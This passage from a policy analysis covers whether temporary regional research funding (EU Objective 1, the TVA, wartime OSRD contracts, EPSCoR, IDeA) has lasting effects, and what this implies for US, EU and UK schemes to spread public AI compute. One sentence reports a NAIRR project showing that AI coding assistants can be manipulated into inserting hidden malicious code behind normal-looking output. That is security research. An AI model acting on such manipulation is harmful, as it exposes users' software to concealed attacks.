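That threshold allows a fair comparison, because a region at 74 percent is very similar to one at 76 percent, but only the first should get the status. A few regions received it despite the rule, so the threshold affected a region's chance of aid but didn't fully determine it. A fuzzy regression discontinuity design compares regions on either side while allowing for such exceptions. Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2018), in *Effects of EU Regional Policy*, used this method on four funding periods between 1989 and 2013 and looked separately at regions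 that gained the status and regions that lost it. Objective 1 status raised growth, but the effect did not last very long, and losing the status reduced growth.

The second result, that losing status has a negative effect on growth, implies that a region loses some of what it gained. Suppose aid makes a region grow one percentage point faster than it otherwise would for seven years, leaving it about 7 percent richer. If the aid had built something permanent, growth could return to its old rate and the region would stay 7 percent richer. If growth instead falls half a point below its old rate, half of the gain will be gone after another seven years and all of it after fourteen.

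Some regions lose the status because their economies grow past the threshold. Others lost it only because poorer countries joined the EU in 2004 and lowered the average. Many received transitional funding.

Abruzzo, in central Italy, entered Objective 1 in 1989 and left in 1996 with no transitional arrangement, which makes it a rare case of aid ending all at once. In *Boulevard of broken dreams*, Barone, David and de Blasio (2016) tested whether the region's growth under the programme continued after the aid ended. They compared Abruzzo with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other regions chosen so that its economy had followed the same path as Abruzzo's before the aid ended. If the mixture tracks the region well before the event, a gap that opens afterwards is a reasonable estimate of the event's effect. Abruzzo fell behind its control after the aid ended, so the programme had not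 produced self-sustaining growth.

Abruzzo is only one region, and the estimate would also pick up anything else that affected it but not its comparison regions in the late 1990s. A more basic problem with applying either study to research is that GDP counts the spending itself. When transfers stop, builders and suppliers lose orders and measured growth falls, even if every road and laboratory the money paid for is still in use. A fall in growth therefore doesn't show that capacity disappeared, only that it was not productive enough to make up for the lost spending. Research is also a tiny part of what these funds support. Both studies give reason to be wary of sudden stops, and the Abruzzo study in particular supports tapering, but neither is much evidence about whether a chemistry group would survive.

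### Farms and factories in the Tennessee Valley

An older American programme, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), had more hopeful results for one industry and discouraging results for another. Congress created the TVA in 1933 to develop a poor region in the South with dams, cheap electricity and other public works. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2014) compares the region's long-run development with that of areas where similar authorities were proposed but never approved by Congress. Because these areas had been plausible candidates, they make a better comparison than the rest of the country.

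Farm employment in the TVA region grew strongly while the federal subsidies lasted, but the gains eventually reversed after they ended. Manufacturing employment also grew, and its gains continued to increase well after the federal transfers stopped. The programme and its ending were the same for both industries, so the difference must lie in the industries themselves.

Kline and Moretti favour agglomeration as the explanation. A factory benefits from other factories nearby because they bring suppliers, trained workers and ideas. Once the subsidy had drawn in enough manufacturers, the region could attract more without it. Farms gain much less from having other farms nearby, so the extra farm jobs depended on the subsidy and disappeared when it ended.

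University research probably resembles both the factories and the farms. A group that trains students whom a neighbouring group hires, or whose seminars draw visitors, is like the factories. A shared instrument whose users need vouchers to pay the fees is more like the farms. The theory of critical mass supports a similar conclusion, but it concerns one group, whereas the TVA result concerns a regional economy with thousands of employers. A small university with a single centre in its field has few neighbours to benefit from.

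The TVA also left behind dams that paid for their own maintenance through electricity sales. Most research awards don't leave behind anything that can support itself this way. A university microscope, for example, rarely earns enough in fees to pay for its technician.

The results are less favourable to regional policy at the national level. Kline and Moretti estimate that the TVA's direct investments raised national manufacturing productivity by more than the programme cost, but that losses in the rest of the country offset the gains from manufacturers clustering together. In their model, manufacturers everywhere gain about the same proportion from extra manufacturing nearby, so when activity moves, the new place gains what the old one loses. Whether research works the same way is an open question. If small and medium-sized groups gain more from an extra colleague than large ones do, as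 Kenna and Berche's model implies, moving some research away from the leading places could still produce a net national gain.

### Wartime research contracts

The Second World War brought a temporary surge in research money, at least part of which went to universities. The US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) contracted with universities and firms for work on radar, medicine and other military needs, and closed after the war. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) used data on all OSRD-funded inventions to find out what later happened to the places that did the work.

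Gross and Sampat compared counties and fields of technology that had a lot of work funded by the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) with those that had less. According to NBER's summary of the study, *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, patenting surged during the war where OSRD funding was highest, fell back to its pre-war level when the war ended, and later rose sharply and kept growing. Gross and Sampat find that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s and extended to high-tech firms and jobs.

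Because of the dip in the middle, an evaluator who visited these places in 1947 would have concluded that the money had left nothing behind. An evaluator who follows up two or three years after a set-aside award ends may wrongly conclude the same about a group that later recovers, though a failed group would look no different at that stage.

The OSRD case is a poor precedent for set-asides for two reasons. First, the later growth was concentrated in counties that had already patented more in the same fields before the war. The working paper's abstract describes the programme as "creating technology clusters", but according to the more careful summary, the wartime effort did not create the clusters as such. It set off forces that made some places grow faster, which widened the gap between regions. Second, OSRD looked for contractors who could deliver quickly, whereas set-asides choose places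 because they are behind. The temporary money had effects for decades where it added to existing strength, which weak regions had less of.

Outside money also continued after OSRD closed. Federally funded research centres opened in the same locations, and during the Cold War the armed forces became large and regular customers for research. The wartime contracts may have been valuable mainly because they put universities and firms in a strong position to win this later funding. A regional group whose award ends in a year of shrinking federal budgets has no comparable new funding to compete for.

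### People or buildings

Set-asides pay for both people and equipment. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) measures how losing scientists and losing buildings each affected scientific output at German universities. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed many scientists, most of them Jewish, and a decade later Allied bombing destroyed university buildings. The study can separate the two effects because some departments lost many colleagues and little space, others lost the reverse, and neither loss depended much on how a department's research was going.

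Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments differed from each other) in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last.

The two losses are equal in percentage terms, but replacing a tenth of a department's buildings might cost more or less than replacing a tenth of its professors, so the result doesn't show which is the better use of money. The dismissed scientists also included some of the most eminent in the world. Clarivate, a company that compiles citation data, notes in an overview of Waldinger's work that the loss of "star" professors did the most harm. A typical regional group would therefore be harmed less by losing a tenth of its staff.

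Clarivate also describes an earlier finding that established scientists who stayed behind published about as much as before, even when they had lost distinguished colleagues. A study of mathematicians found that younger scientists were affected. If this is how the damage lasted, a department that loses its best people can look healthy for years while its senior staff keep publishing, and the harm appears in the next generation. Publication counts taken soon after an award ends may therefore mislead in the opposite direction from the wartime patents.

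In a summary for the Impact of Social Sciences blog, Waldinger warns that it's not entirely clear how much the findings can inform current policy, because science now relies far more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. He still thinks spending money to attract good scientists may be worthwhile. His warning applies most to experimental physics and biology, and much less to mathematics.

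The war in Ukraine is a modern case of a country losing both scientists and facilities. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, reports that the number of papers by Ukrainian scientists fell by about 10 percent, that about 5 percent of the most prolific scientists are publishing with a foreign affiliation, and that 22 percent of the top universities have suffered physical destruction. The German result would suggest that the departures matter more in the long run if the scientists don't return and somebody pays to rebuild. It is too early to know, and a country at war also loses research time in many other ways.

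The German evidence suggests that Europe's Teaming centres would do better to spend the temporary Horizon grant on buildings and equipment and the matching funds on people. They mostly do the reverse, so when the grant ends, the buildings stay but the salaries stop, even though Waldinger found that people were the hardest to replace. NIH's new COBRE rules reduce this problem by making the university pay at least half of each investigator's salary from the start. EPSCoR's awards, which seldom mention hiring, avoid it only because they fund fewer lasting posts.

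### When gains lasted

Gains lasted where there was a source of income other than the original programme. Manufacturers in the Tennessee Valley had customers, and the wartime laboratories had Cold War funding. Gains in Abruzzo and in Tennessee Valley farm employment did not last, and nothing had replaced the aid or the subsidy behind them. A university group needs both open grants and permanent funding for salaries to replace programme money. The audit of the widening measures found that many centres had begun to win open grants but had no firm promise of permanent salary funding.

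Existing strength also helped, which is a problem for policies meant to help weak regions. Wartime money had its lasting effect in counties that were already inventive. Within Europe, the eligible countries that participated most in the widening measures tended to have the largest increases in their share of ordinary EU research money, and they were often the better-connected ones at the start. Funders can choose places that are weak overall but have one good department in the relevant field. This probably makes the research more likely to last, but it does little for places with no such department.

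How quickly the money stops also matters, though the evidence for this is thinner. Abruzzo's exit was abrupt and its growth suffered, but Becker and colleagues found a loss among regions in general, including many that had transitional support. Phasing money out gradually gives people time to look for other funding but doesn't create new sources of it.

None of these cases closely matches a university research group that has lost a reserved award. The departments Waldinger studied are the right kind of unit, but they lost staff to persecution, and those who remained worked under a dictatorship and then in a ruined country. The wartime contractors included universities, but these were chosen because they were strong. The Tennessee Valley and Abruzzo are whole economies, too large to show what happens to a research group. Teaming centres and ERA Chairs match on both the unit and the award,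 but evidence on what happens after the awards end is missing. The second-call Teaming grants date from 2019 and 2020 and can run until 2026, so a survey around 2030 of all 25 Horizon 2020 centres, including the one that was terminated, would give the first good count of how many outlive their EU money.

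## What do set-asides cost, and who gains from them?

A set-aside can build lasting research groups and still be a poor use of money, since the same money could have paid for research elsewhere. Critics say that set-asides move money from proposals that reviewers rated higher to ones they rated lower, and that eligibility by state helps some strong universities while excluding weak ones in other states. Supporters reply that an extra dollar achieves less at a university that already has plenty of funding, and that talent is spread more widely than money. They also make the political argument that an agency with grantees in every state is harder to cut.

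### How big could the loss be?

EPSCoR's $251 million in FY 2025 was about 3.7 percent of the research and education money that the legal target covers. If its awards produced only 80 percent as much good research per dollar as ordinary grants would have, the loss was about 0.75 percent of what that total could have produced. If they produced only half as much, the loss was 1.9 percent. The effect on American science as a whole is small either way, though it looks larger as a number of grants. NSF says its average research grant that year paid $192,400 a year for three years, so EPSCoR's budget would have funded about 435 grants on top of the 5,800 that NSF made.

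COSMOS's evaluators found that EPSCoR at first left excellent proposals to NSF's ordinary programmes, presumably because reserved money would do most for researchers who were nearly competitive. That makes sense as training. But a researcher whose excellent proposal narrowly missed an ordinary grant would have had a better chance of funding with a slightly weaker proposal.

Co-funding avoids this problem because the proposal has already passed ordinary review. The loss is only the difference in quality between it and the next proposal in line. But most of EPSCoR's money goes to infrastructure awards that only eligible states compete for, so nobody knows how the winning proposals compare with the research they displaced.

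### Do better scores mean better research?

Wahls (2016), in *Biases in grant proposal success rates, funding rates and award sizes affect*, cites several studies that found little evidence that reviewers' ratings predict results, an assumption behind the case against set-asides. At NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, the funded projects with the worst scores produced as many papers as those with the best, and had as much citation impact per dollar. Studies of two other NIH institutes and of NSF also found little or no link between ratings and results.

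These studies suggest that the exact ranking of proposals near the top matters little, so co-funding one that just missed the funding line probably sacrifices almost no research output. They cover only funded proposals, so they don't show how proposals that reviewers ranked far below the line would have done.

### Does money go further where there is less of it?

Wahls also compared states, using all NIH research project grants from FY 2004 to FY 2013. Annual funding per person ranged from $2.30 in Puerto Rico to $283 in Massachusetts. In the best-funded quarter of states, 22 percent of applications succeeded, compared with 12 percent in the worst-funded quarter, and the average grant was about $106,000 a year larger. Part of the difference in grant size arises because the best-funded quarter received 64 percent of NIH's large P01 grants, while the worst-funded quarter received 3 percent.

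Wahls calls these differences biases. Fair review would also lead to them if the proposals differed in quality, so he checked what the money produced. For each state, he counted the papers published from 2011 to 2013 that cited its 2011 grants and divided by its 2011 grant money. The number of papers per dollar had no significant association with funding per person, and the best-funded quarter of states had the lowest average of the four quarters.

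Whether similar output per dollar suggests unfair review depends on whether reviewers can tell good proposals from bad. If they can, the projects funded in a state where 12 percent of applications succeed should be better, other things being equal, than those in a state where 22 percent do. Similar output would then mean that the first state's applicants were weaker on average and that the reviewers were right. If reviewers can't tell, similar output suggests that the applicants were equally good and the lower success rate was unfair. Wahls's case assumes they can't, so it depends heavily on the studies of review scores.

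Papers per dollar also measures what the average dollar produces, while a set-aside should depend on what the next dollar would add. Suppose a professor writes two papers a year without a grant and three with a grant of $100,000. If all three papers cite the grant, the count is 30 papers per million dollars, but the grant added only one paper, or 10 per million. Papers per dollar may also be lower in Massachusetts because salaries there are higher. So the evidence is consistent with diminishing returns at heavily funded universities but doesn't establish them. Kenna and Berche's model of group size also suggests diminishing returns, but it concerns groups, not states.

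Wahls proposes that NIH fund the same percentage of applications from every state. This rule would be simple, but it would reward states for submitting more applications regardless of quality. He accepts that it would not end the concentration of funding, because he attributes the disparities as much to where scientists live as to bias.

Much of the evidence in favour of set-asides comes from people in states that would gain from them. Wahls works at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. *Geographic inequality in funding by National Institutes of Health negatively impacts almost* (Caulder, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four authors, all at the University of South Carolina. It cites their earlier finding that EPSCoR states produced more publications and citations per federal research dollar than other states. One of the four, Prakash Nagarkatti, chaired the board of the EPSCoR/IDeA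 Foundation, which lobbies for these programmes, when Roll Call's *Underfunded states to get boost in high-tech research money* quoted him. That article attributes a similar claim about output per dollar to Mridul Gautam of the University of Nevada, Reno, who then chaired the coalition of EPSCoR states. The underlying data are mostly public, so others can check the arithmetic. It is harder to check whether output per dollar is the right measure, and that measure happens to suit small research systems.

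### Is talent spread more widely than money?

Caulder and colleagues compared the 23 states eligible for IDeA with the other 27. In FY 2022 the IDeA states had 15.7 percent of the population and received 6.4 percent of NIH's money, which was $45 per person, compared with $120 in the other states. The gap is smaller relative to federal taxes. The IDeA states received $4,617 for every million dollars they paid, and the other states received $7,903. Universities in the IDeA states awarded 11.8 percent of the country's doctorates in 2020 but employed 6.2 percent of its postdoctoral researchers.

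The two workforce figures support different conclusions. These states have nearly twice as many doctorates as their NIH funding would suggest, although the count covers all fields, not just biomedicine. Their number of postdoctoral researchers is almost exactly what their funding would suggest. But grants pay for many postdoctoral posts, so that match may only show that young researchers go where the money is.

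The IDeA programme has changed the distribution of NIH funding very little. Eligible states received 4.7 percent of the money in 1992, the year before the programme began. Their share was 7.2 percent in 2002 and 6.5 percent in 2022. The programme itself now pays out about $430 million a year. Without that money, their share in 2022 would have been roughly 5.3 percent, about half a percentage point higher than in 1992.

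### Strong universities in small states

Even if funding should shift to places that get less of it, states are a crude way to define those places. The table combines Wahls's figures with the list of IDeA states that Caulder and colleagues use.

| State | NIH research project grants per person, yearly average FY 2004–13 | Eligible for IDeA |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | $101.95 | Yes |
| Vermont | $75.24 | Yes |
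| New Hampshire | $57.85 | Yes |
| *National average* | *$53.68* | |
| Texas | $32.50 | No |
| New Jersey | $22.32 | No |
| Florida | $17.59 | No |

Rhode Island received almost six times as much per person as Florida, but only Rhode Island can apply for the reserved money. EPSCoR has the same problem. In FY 2025 Rhode Island, home of Brown University, received $81.68 million from NSF, nearly as much as Louisiana, which has about four times the population.

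Weak universities in large states lose the most from this rule. NSF publishes separate figures for several groups, including "emerging research institutions", which are universities that win relatively little federal research money. Subtracting the figures for EPSCoR universities from the national totals gives the rates for universities elsewhere.

| Type of university | Funding rate in EPSCoR jurisdictions, FY 2025 | Funding rate elsewhere |
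|---|---|---|
| All universities | 24% | 19% |
| Emerging research institutions | 24% | 16% |
| Minority-serving institutions | 21% | 17% |
| Historically Black colleges and universities | 21% | 14% |

The middle column probably includes EPSCoR's own awards. If emerging research institutions in the eligible states won those awards in proportion to their proposals, their success rate in ordinary competition was about 20 percent, still above the 16 percent for similar universities elsewhere. About 87 percent of proposals from emerging institutions came from outside the eligible states, and within those states about three-quarters of NSF's money for universities went to institutions outside the emerging group. A set-aside defined by institution would therefore reach many more weak universities. But it would spread the money over hundreds of campuses, many in cities that already have strong research,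 and would probably do less for regions that have almost none.

### The fight over 20 percent

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a physicist, raised this objection when Congress debated what became the CHIPS and Science Act. According to Roll Call, he complained that Brown could get EPSCoR money, but rural institutions in Illinois couldn't because the University of Chicago won such large grants. He had proposed different criteria in earlier Congresses but won little support.

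The push for a 20 percent share came from the Senate. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on the commerce committee, argued for geographic diversity, and the committee's Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, backed him. The House bill left the provision out. Foster still voted for the final law, which kept the 20 percent share but phased it in through FY 2029 and made it binding only as far as practicable.

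The difference between the chambers is not surprising, since the 25 eligible states elect half of the Senate but, with roughly a fifth of the population, only about a fifth of the House. Self-interest can't explain everything, though, because Cantwell represents Washington state, which isn't eligible.

The compromise was also easier to accept because the same law promised NSF far more money. If NSF's budget had doubled while the reserved share rose from 15.5 to 20 percent, everyone else's funding would still have grown by almost 90 percent. With a flat budget, the same change costs everyone else about 5 percent. The promised increase never came. The amount authorised for FY 2026 was $17.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), but Congress appropriated less than half of that.

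### A programme without exits

The same law froze EPSCoR's membership through FY 2027. This suspended a rule that, at least in principle, penalized success by ending a state's access to the reserved awards if it won too large a share of NSF's money. Alabama, already above the old limit, received $12.42 million from EPSCoR in FY 2025, about an eighth of its NSF funding. South Carolina, Louisiana and Iowa are just below the limit, with shares of 0.71 to 0.73 percent.

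The penalty probably deterred few researchers. A scientist in Iowa who wins an average NSF grant gets all of it and raises the state's share by about two-thousandths of a percentage point. University leaders and state EPSCoR offices have more reason to care, but little control over how many proposals researchers write.

The freeze removes a deadline along with the penalty. A university with a COBRE knows when the money will stop and can plan to take over the salaries. EPSCoR awards end too, but a state that can't leave the programme can always compete for the next one, so its universities can put off deciding whether to take over the salaries.

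The 20 percent target gives NSF its own reason to keep successful states eligible. If Alabama's grants had not counted in FY 2025, the eligible share would have been 19.0 percent instead of 20.5. Without South Carolina, Louisiana and Iowa as well, it would have been about 15.5 percent, below that year's target of 16.5. These four states, which are the nearest to leaving or already past the point of leaving, supply almost a quarter of the money that NSF counts. If the old limit returns in FY 2028, NSF will no longer be able to count Alabama's grants, just as the target climbs towards 20 percent. Congress could ease this conflict by letting a state's grants count for some years after it leaves.

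### A share of a shrinking budget

Reserving money for EPSCoR states has not protected them from the administration's proposed cuts. The FY 2026 request proposed cutting both NSF and EPSCoR by 56.9 percent. The FY 2027 request would cut NSF's discretionary budget by about 55 percent and EPSCoR's budget to $107.7 million, 57 percent below FY 2025. The one exception within EPSCoR is a fellowship for graduate students in eligible states, which would keep its $20.6 million while NSF's main graduate fellowship would lose 43 percent.

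Congress did protect them. NSF's FY 2026 appropriation was only 3 percent below the previous year's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). For FY 2027, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 in May to approve $7 billion for NSF (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). The Senate committee's draft, published in November, provides $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for science funding. The two chambers have not agreed, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

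The table estimates how much funding the FY 2027 target of 18 percent would guarantee under each proposal. As the law requires, the estimates exclude polar programmes and the running of large facilities. For FY 2025, the same method gives the total implied by NSF's own percentage. The House and Senate rows both assume that the two amounts excluded stay at their FY 2025 level, and the Senate row also assumes that research and education get the same as in FY 2026.

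| Proposal for FY 2027 | NSF discretionary budget | Total the target covers | 18 percent of that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | $8.83 billion | about $6.5 billion | about $1,170 million |
| House bill | $7.0 billion | about $4.8 billion | about $860 million |
| Administration's request | $3.96 billion | about $2.2 billion | about $390 million |

Under the administration's request, EPSCoR jurisdictions would need 63 percent of the covered total to keep the $1,373 million they received in FY 2025. Under the Senate's figure, the set-aside would also guarantee them less than they already get, because their current share is above the target. The size of NSF's budget now matters much more to these jurisdictions than a few points in the set-aside percentage.

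An appropriation is also no longer a reliable guide to what NSF will spend. Over the past year NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had meant for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). Congress had said that no NSF directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its FY 2024 level. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the six traditional research directorates fell by a combined 16 percent and that all six are below that floor. If NSF can miss such a clear limit, a target that applies only as far as practicable offers weak protection.

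The political argument for set-asides is that they give more members of Congress a reason to defend the whole budget. A percentage should do this better than a fixed sum, because states with a guaranteed share gain whenever the total grows. The Senate, where eligible states have half the seats, proposed about $2 billion more for NSF than the House did in both FY 2026 and FY 2027. Susan Collins, who chairs its appropriations committee, represents Maine, an EPSCoR state. But the Senate also proposed a modest increase for NASA's science programmes, which have no guaranteed share for these states, while the House sought a 17 percent cut (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Senators may simply favour science agencies more than House members do.

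Any protection NSF has received has also been against cuts and has not made its budget grow. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder 2026), a critical history by a long-time advocate for the agency, finds that the appropriations committees have been NSF's most dependable supporters. After inflation, though, NSF's FY 2026 budget was almost exactly the same as in FY 2006.

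## What does the record predict for spreading public AI compute?

Unlike EPSCoR, the main American schemes for spreading AI compute don't reserve money for a list of eligible places. One lends researchers time on machines that may be thousands of miles away, and another will pay for staff at about ten regional hubs if somebody else buys the machines. Both are too new for their long-term effects to be known, so any claim about those effects is an inference from EPSCoR, the Engineering Research Centers and Europe's Teaming centres.

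### How unequal access is

The gap between companies and universities is much larger than any gap between states. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) used data on about 500 large AI clusters to estimate that companies' share of the clusters' computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The United States had about three-quarters of the total and China about 15 percent. The data cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI compute, so these shares are rough.

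The largest cluster in that data, which xAI built in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips in March 2025. Isambard-AI, the public machine that the UK opened in Bristol the same year, has 5,448, and researchers from the whole country share it. Memphis is in Tennessee, a former EPSCoR state, but the cluster is private, so being nearby gives researchers at the local university no right to use it.

In its call for proposals for regional hubs, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), NSF describes access to AI computing among American universities as "highly uneven across the nation". It gives no figures, and a count would be hard to make because departments buy their own machines and also rent time from cloud companies. But NSF's own large computing projects are mostly at a few established centres. Its new national computing facility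 is in Austin, Texas, and the listed partner sites include long-standing centres in Illinois, Pittsburgh and San Diego. None of these is in an EPSCoR jurisdiction.

That is probably sensible for supercomputers, which need experienced operators and can be used almost entirely over a network, unlike a microscope, which needs someone there to load the sample. So a region can gain access to compute without hosting a machine, but it then gets few of the jobs that come with running one.

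### NAIRR

Researchers apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) for machine time, cloud credits or access to models and data, which they use remotely. NSF leads the scheme with 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors, and it started as a pilot in January 2024. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, over 600 research teams and 6,000 students had used it by its second anniversary, with users in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 teams and educators after two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 projects at about the same time, presumably leaving out some of the teaching accounts.

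The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*), but NSF has decided to make NAIRR permanent. It has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. The centre will run a single portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the compute. The award does not seem to pay for much compute, so the amount available will still depend on what agencies and companies choose to contribute each year.

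NSF has not said how the allocations divide between EPSCoR jurisdictions and other states. The phrase "all 50 states" is little guide, because it would be true even if the 25 EPSCoR states and Puerto Rico had only one team each, or 26 of the 600 teams (about 4 percent). If the jurisdictions had teams in proportion to their population, they would have about 120. A count of teams could also mislead, because a small trial allocation counts the same as a large training run. Chip-hours by state would be more useful, and the operations centre should be able to report them once all requests go through one portal.

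NSF's examples of NAIRR projects include two close to AI safety. At the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, in an EPSCoR state, researchers used NAIRR compute to show that someone can manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looks normal. The other is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University in Boston, which lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. NSF picked these projects to show NAIRR at its best, so they are evidence that such work is possible from these places, but not that it is common.

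A NAIRR allocation leaves no machine behind when it ends, but it also creates no salaries for a university to take over, so it avoids the funding cliff that hurt the Engineering Research Centers. Its lasting value depends on what researchers do with the computing time. A group with no money for compute could use an allocation to get the preliminary results that make an ordinary grant proposal convincing. NAIRR time isn't reserved for particular states, so a group that wins it repeatedly also shows that it can compete, at least for compute.

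### The AI Infrastructure Hubs

NSF's State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs are closer to a regional programme. NSF expects to make about ten five-year awards of $4 million to $12 million each, with no more than one per state or multi-state region. The expected total is $40 million to $100 million, so the average award could be about $4 million to $10 million. The first deadline was 4 November 2026, and there will be another each November. NSF does not seem to have announced any winners yet.

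A hub is a consortium of universities and colleges, preferably including state government, companies and charities. NSF will pay for system administrators, security specialists, "facilitators" who help scientists use the machines, faculty training, new course materials and coordination among the partners. It will not pay for computing, data, software, networking, storage or cloud services. The consortium must supply all of those for the full five years and show that it already has them or is acquiring them.

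NSF describes its role as catalytic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that pooling would provide compute on a scale "no federal program" could achieve alone. If that works, a small amount of federal money will bring in a lot of state and private money. The condition may also avoid the late and vague promises of matching money that troubled Teaming, because NSF asks for letters of commitment or vendor quotes before it makes an award. But a vendor quote only shows what the compute would cost, so reviewers who accept one without a named payer would repeat Europe's mistake.

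It is also unclear what NSF could do if a state withdrew its money in the third year. The rules forbid applicants from including voluntary cost sharing in their budgets, so the promised compute does not appear in the award's accounts. NSF could presumably end the award, but that would take away the staff as well.

### Does the compute rule favour places that already have money?

The call gives no preference to EPSCoR jurisdictions. Its only stated tie-breaker is a lower indirect cost rate, the percentage a university adds to a grant for overheads. The limit of one award per state spreads the money somewhat, since California and New York can't win several each. But ten awards would leave most states without a hub in the first round unless several winners are multi-state regions.

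Requiring applicants to bring their own compute, however, favors populous states. A $20 million cluster would cost about 50 cents per resident in California and about $34 per resident in Wyoming. A small state can propose a small cluster, but NSF expects awards to grow with the number of people served and the scale of the resources. The states that can raise the least will therefore tend to get the least help with staff.

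Poorer states have some ways around this. EPSCoR awards have often paid for computing, so many of these states already own computers they could offer, though machines bought for ordinary scientific computing may be of little use for AI. Poorer states can also join with richer neighbours. *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research* (Albertson 2026) describes a computing consortium that 15 universities in ten southern states announced in October. Seven of the states are in EPSCoR, Missouri and Tennessee used to be, and the tenth is Texas, with the University of Texas at Austin and Texas A&M.

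Albertson does not mention the NSF programme, but this is the kind of partnership NSF has asked for. The members say they have already invested about $1 billion in AI. If the consortium won the largest possible award, $12 million over five years, and split it equally, each university would get $160,000 a year, enough for roughly one specialist. A university that joined the bid could not join or submit another that year, because an institution can appear in just one proposal. For the University of Arkansas, access to machines on the scale of those in Texas may well be more useful than a small hub of its own. The risk is that the machines and most of the skilled staff end up in Texas.

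NSF has a slight reason to favour a bid led from Arkansas, because the whole award would then count towards its target for EPSCoR jurisdictions. But $12 million is about 0.2 percent of the money the target covers, so this is unlikely to influence its choice much.

The universities committed the $1 billion before NSF had awarded anything, so a hub built on it could report a huge ratio of outside to federal funding without having caused any of the spending. A fair evaluation would count only compute that partners agreed to buy after NSF issued the call in July 2026, and would compare it with what similar states bought without an award. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell intend to support participants, but they also sell the equipment. Discounts from them would help a poor state in the first five years but might leave it with a supplier it can't afford afterwards.

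### State, European and British schemes

New York is ahead of most states. Its Empire AI consortium, which the governor announced in 2024, started with more than $400 million, with up to $275 million from the state and the rest from universities and private donors. Its members share a cluster in Buffalo. A consortium like this could meet NSF's compute requirement immediately, using machines it would have had even without NSF.

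California has the most AI companies of any state, but its equivalent, CalCompute, is still mostly a plan. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, set up a consortium to design a public cloud cluster and called for a report by 1 January 2027, but made the work depend on funding from the legislature.

The European Union also funds AI Factories, each of which combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help researchers and small companies use it. The EU pays up to half the cost of a new machine, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 factories in 16 countries. Of the 15 countries that qualify for Horizon Europe's widening measures, seven host a total of eight factories, and five others have "antennas", local offices that give users remote access to a factory elsewhere.

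Countries that won about 14 percent of Horizon Europe's money in its first three years got 42 percent of the factories. The factories differ greatly in size, so these countries' share of the compute may be much smaller. Still, the result suggests that a matching requirement does not have to exclude poorer places if they must cover only half the cost. NSF's rules require the consortium to pay the entire compute bill.

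The UK has taken a more centralised approach with its AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free computing time on national machines, mainly Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government said in 2025 that it would expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. Like NAIRR, the resource serves researchers wherever they work, and its first machines went to cities that already had strong universities.

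| Scheme | Who pays for the compute | What else it provides | How long | Regional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Federal agencies and companies | Portal, training and user support | Operations centre funded for five years | None |
| AI Infrastructure Hubs | The regional consortium | NSF money for staff and training | Five years | One award per state or region |
| Empire AI | New York State, universities and donors | A shared cluster | Depends on state and members | Members are in New York |
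| CalCompute | Not settled | A plan for a public cluster | Depends on state funding | California |
| EU AI Factories | EU up to half, host country and partners the rest | Support staff and training | Current EU budget ends in 2027 | Host country must contribute |
| UK AI Research Resource | National government | Free access for researchers | Expansion planned to 2030 | None |

### What would be left after five years

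Computing hardware loses its value faster than most research equipment. The performance a dollar buys has recently doubled roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, a $20 million cluster would do the same work after five years as a new one costing $5 million. It would fall much further behind the leading companies' clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the largest AI clusters had been doubling every nine months, which would mean about a hundredfold increase in five years. Even if that pace slows, a state would have to keep buying hardware just to maintain its universities' position relative to others.

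This is a good argument for NSF's decision to fund people. Chips bought with a federal grant would be worth little by the early 2030s, while a trained facilitator could still be helping researchers use the next machine. The Engineering Research Centers also found that staff are the cost other funders least like to cover. Companies that readily give a university chips with their name on them may be less willing to pay for a security specialist.

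But Europe's Teaming centres are exposed because they also rely on temporary money for salaries. NSF's call includes no taper or promise of renewal. Unlike NIH's new COBRE rules, it doesn't require universities to pay any part of the salaries at any point. A hub could put all of its facilitators on five-year contracts.

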